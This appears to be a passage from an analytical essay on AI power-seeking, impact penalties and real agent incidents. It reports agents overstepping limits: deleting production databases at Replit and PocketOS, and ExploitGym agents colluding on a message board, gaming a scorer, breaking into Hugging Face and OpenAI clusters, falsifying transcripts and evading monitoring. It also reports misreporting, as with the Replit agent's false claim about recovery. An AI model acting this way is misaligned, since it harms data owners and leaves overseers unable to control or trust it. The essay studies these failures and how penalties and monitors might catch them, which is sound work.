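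The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five goals, in which access to the off-switch outweighs low impact. Nayebi enforces this ranking by setting the weights far enough apart. Suppose the task scores between −1 and 1 and has a weight of 1, so the agent can gain at most 2 points by doing it better. If the smallest breach of the low-impact rule scores −0.5, a weight of 5 turns this into a loss of 2.5, which is more than the agent could gain on the task by breaking the rule.

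This reasoning fails if a breach can be arbitrarily small, because the loss from it could then be smaller than the gain on the task. Nayebi suggests rounding each impact up to the next fixed step or ignoring impacts below a threshold.

The off-switch term compares the chance that the switch works after the agent acts with the chance that it would work if the agent had done nothing at that step. The low-impact term averages similar comparisons over a list of scores, which can include whether the switch is within reach, whether the power supply is intact and whether the agent's goals are unchanged.

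Nayebi proves that these terms produce the behaviour he wants in a single-round game. The best policy is to propose an action and wait for a person's approval, to tell the truth, and to leave the off-switch and the scores on the low-impact list as they would otherwise have been. This policy meets all the safety goals at once, so the proof doesn't cover cases where preserving the off-switch would require a large impact.

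An agent can be corrigible without doing people any good. To prove that people also benefit on average, or at least don't lose, Nayebi also assumes that they switch the agent off whenever their information suggests its action would be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself isn't harmful on average.

He gives another theorem for games with many rounds, which allows for errors in learning and planning and covers copies that the agent makes of itself, provided that they inherit its goals. But the workshop paper's conditions restrict the theorem to very short-sighted agents. Each safety margin must be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible total of the five weighted goals, where γ is the discount factor. The margin for low impact is also smaller than the low-impact weight, which is less than a quarter of that total, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward one step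 away less than a ninth as much as an immediate one, whereas the agents that worry Turner and Shah plan far ahead.

Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. He says his results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

Two of the five goals could fail to discourage a quiet takeover. If the off-switch still works afterwards, the off-switch term is unaffected. The low-impact term reflects the agent's control of the conglomerate only if some score on the list depends on who controls it. Nayebi expects a varied list to penalize an agent for accumulating options, but his proofs don't specify which scores it should contain. The strongest protection is probably the rule that the agent must wait for approval, but it works only if people recognise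 that they are approving a takeover. That could be hard if the takeover looks like a long series of routine purchases.

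## AI agents that deleted data or entered other systems in 2025 and 2026

The cases so far have been thought experiments and simulations. In 2025 and 2026, companies and their customers reported real harm caused by AI agents. Some of these agents destroyed data without gaining anything from it. Others gained access to many computers but did very little damage to them.

The incidents can show whether destruction and gains in power occur separately in real systems. They also let us try the definitions of power-seeking on behaviour that nobody invented to illustrate them. They can't confirm or refute Turner's conjecture, which is about what causes catastrophes, because none of them was a catastrophe. We also can't use them to estimate how often agents misbehave, because people report striking failures and rarely count the similar tasks that went well.

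### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. A code freeze was in force, so nobody was supposed to change the software, and Lemkin had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. The agent still deleted the production database, the live database that holds a business's real records. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had disregarded his instructions.

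The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it manually, and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* quoted a post in which he wrote that the rollback had worked after all.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change live code. These measures limit what the agent can do, so they would help even if its goals stayed the same.

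We know little about why the agent deleted the database. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the disaster 95 out of 100. But a language model can produce a plausible explanation for a mistake without any insight into what caused it. The agent had also just been wrong about whether the data was recoverable.

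In a similar incident in April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. A single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database and its backups, deleted both. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

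An AI agent deleted a PocketOS storage volume to resolve a credential mismatch. It used an access token it had found, which PocketOS hadn't realised would allow such a deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports these details and notes that some rest on the agent's own account. PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reported that Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, and issued tokens with broad permissions.

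Each deletion left the agent able to do less than before, and the owners lost control of their data for a while, much like the office workers whose locks the careless robot flooded. The PocketOS case is less clear-cut because the agent used a token that nobody had meant it to use. But the agent gained power when it found the token, and it didn't need to seek any further access to delete the data.

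The two cases also differ in how easily people could correct the mistake. Turner expected that people could deal with smaller side effects as long as they kept power over the system. The Replit deletion fits this expectation well, since Lemkin could restore the data. At PocketOS, one command destroyed both the data and the ordinary means of restoring it. An agent can therefore make its mistakes hard to correct without taking any power from people.

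### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the *flag*, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents, which ran on several of its models, to work separately and without the internet, but they got around both restrictions.

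OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, on 26 August 2026. The same day, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for about 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, for about 5%.

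Many of the agents couldn't solve their tasks as instructed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. From then on, most of their joint work went into finding a way to fool this check.

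Early coverage, such as Fortune (2026), said the agents broke in to find answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face, and many were already confident that their own tasks had no legitimate solution.

OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so agents that already had the right flag could have passed by submitting it. Instead, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found that none of this improved their scores.

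The agents seem to have done little damage to Hugging Face's systems. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been mapping what it could do. In the days before the main incident, however, heavy activity by agents had knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services as a side effect. During the incident, a few agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

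A small minority of agents declined to take part in the attack because they considered it unethical. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

The investigation has important limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't read the more than a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. It made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. Agents had also falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Their agreement with OpenAI didn't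 cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Was the break-in power-seeking?

The agents as a group sought power, judging by the result of their actions. They gained credentials, other people's servers and administrator rights, which would be useful for almost any goal. They would have gained none of these if they had stopped or submitted the flags they had.

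It is less clear that each agent sought power for itself. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer or used up its budget, so access gained later could not increase its own abilities. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn about the scorer. This reduced their own abilities but increased the group's. POWER is defined for a single agent, and the definition doesn't specify whether 700 agents with a shared message board count as one agent or 700.

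Motive is the most interesting criterion here because the agents wanted access for such a narrow purpose. Someone who breaks into an office to read one file may have no use for the office keys. If every agent had entered Hugging Face only to read about the scorer, we could describe the break-in as an extreme way of cheating on a test.

An agent with a narrow task can still seek power. The cleaning robot, for example, forced open a key cabinet because the master key would let it do more later. Some of OpenAI's agents behaved similarly. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), published under the same title, lists obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials among the agents' reasons for joining the attack. OpenAI found that some agents stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the "collective".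 Power-seeking was therefore one motive for the attack, though probably not the main one.

This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, since agents with many different tasks found the same kinds of access useful. However, the tasks were all versions of one test with one scorer, so they were much more alike than the goals in Turner's theorems. The agents may also have been following habits from training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced these attempts. OpenAI also thinks the unauthorised communication came from training in which models were allowed to work together.

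The break-in was power-seeking if judged by its effect on others, because Hugging Face lost exclusive control of some of its servers and data until it cut the agents off on 13 July. The two deletions also count as power-seeking under this test, because Lemkin and Crane lost control of their data. The test therefore can't distinguish an agent that gains access from one that destroys things.

METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The break-in supports this recommendation. Investigators could tell whether the agents wanted information or access only because they had the agents' written reasoning, since the list of servers the agents reached would have been the same in either case.

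### How developers test for the two kinds of harm

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes a test of destructive actions. Testers plant a user's changes and data in the environment where a model works, and the model should complete its task without overwriting them. One score measures only whether the model avoided overwriting anything, and a second also requires it to complete the task correctly. Sol is the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, and Terra and Luna are smaller and cheaper.

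| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The second score is needed because an agent that did nothing would get a perfect 1 on the first. If both scores are shares of the same runs, GPT-5.5 left the user's data alone in 88% of runs but failed the task in half of those. OpenAI had previously given its models extra instructions to be careful. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without those instructions, which may explain why Sol did slightly worse at avoidance.

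OpenAI also tests whether models ask for confirmation before risky steps. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other actions, within 0.02 of GPT-5.5 in each case. Asking for confirmation should help against both kinds of harm, because it lets a person refuse a deletion or a login.

OpenAI tests a new model for overreach by simulating how it would behave on employees' past coding work. GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although this was still rare. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI puts deleting cloud data without approval, disabling monitoring systems and bypassing security controls in the same category of serious actions. Users have reported such problems too. The software company Hyrax (2026) described a developer's screenshot of a message from Sol stating that it had cleared his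 live database by running destructive tests, but a screenshot is weak evidence of what happened.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure without authorisation while attempting ExploitGym. The rate of such compromises could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran a model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. A low score on such a test may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model would behave in a different setting.

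OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports progress on both kinds of harm. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. It was also better at staying within its authorised scope, and in tests that simulated browsing and office work it was significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as losing data or gaining excessive access. Part of this improvement may be OpenAI catching up with Anthropic, since the LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra* rates Sol as much worse than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models at resisting planted instructions and avoiding destructive actions.

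A combined figure for deletions and unauthorised access can hide a rise in one of them. If one model receives 80 serious flags for deletions and 20 for access, and the next receives 20 and 30, the total halves from 100 to 50 even though flags for access rise by half. The results for GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra don't include a clear case of a model improving on one kind of harm and getting worse on the other. Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on both, and Astra did better than Sol on both.

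The agent at PocketOS may not have known what its command would delete, and a more knowledgeable model should make fewer mistakes of that kind. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were exceeding their task, so more knowledge wouldn't have stopped them and might have made them better at breaking in.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a monitoring system that examines Astra's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access or unrequested destructive changes, and can pause or stop the agent. However, OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra also sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring in tests where OpenAI told it to do so. If agents' written reasoning continues to become less incriminating, judging power-seeking by motive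 will become harder, and investigators will have to rely more on what agents did and gained.

### What the penalties would have registered

All the claims here about the penalties are inferences. Nobody has calculated the penalties for these incidents, and language-model agents don't have a precise reward function from which to calculate attainable utility.

| Penalty | The deleted databases | The break-in at Hugging Face |
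|---|---|---|
| On the amount of data changed | Large | Small compared with the access gained |
| On losses, for random goals | A loss, if the goals concern the data | Little or nothing |
| On gains and losses, for random goals | The same loss | A large gain for the group, but little for most single agents |
| On gains, for the agent's own goal | Nothing | Depends on which scoring rule we assume |

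The size of the loss at Replit depends on whether the agent could have restored the database. If it could have done so in five steps and had a discount factor of 0.99, its ability to achieve any randomly chosen goal would have fallen by at most about 5% of the maximum. If the data was gone for good, the loss could have been far larger. The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, so a penalty based on its own predictions might have been much too large, which is safer than one that is too small.

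The PocketOS agent probably made the opposite error and underestimated the loss. If it expected its command to affect only a test copy, it would have predicted almost no loss and received almost no penalty. A method that relies on reviewers, such as Calibrated Collective Oversight, would have helped only if a reviewer had realised that the volume held live data.

An increase-only penalty on the agent's own goal would have penalized neither deletion. It might have penalized the PocketOS agent for finding the token, if the token made the agent better able to finish its task. But as with the biology textbook in the virus laboratory, that penalty could have been about the same as the one for reading a useful manual.

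The same penalty would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, one of the largest known break-ins by AI agents, only if it were calculated from the stricter scoring rule that the agents mistakenly believed in. Under that rule, learning how to fool the scorer would have counted as a gain. Under the real rule, an agent that already had the correct flag could earn full marks immediately, so breaking into another company's servers couldn't raise its attainable score, and the penalty would have been zero.

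A two-sided penalty on random goals should do better, because servers and credentials help with many goals. But the usual baseline is what would happen if one agent did nothing and all the others carried on. Suppose access to Hugging Face doubles what every agent on the board can do, and the others have a 99% chance of getting in without one particular agent's help. If its help raises the chance to 99.1%, its expected ability rises by only 0.05%. Adding up the penalties for 700 such agents gives only about 35%, although the group has almost doubled its ability.

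The few agents that made the crucial discoveries would have received larger penalties, but most of the others could have joined with almost no penalty. To prevent this, designers would have to compare the attack with a world in which the whole group did nothing, and so would need to know which agents belonged to the group. At OpenAI, one team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who handled the first security incident in July didn't know that the agents were working together.
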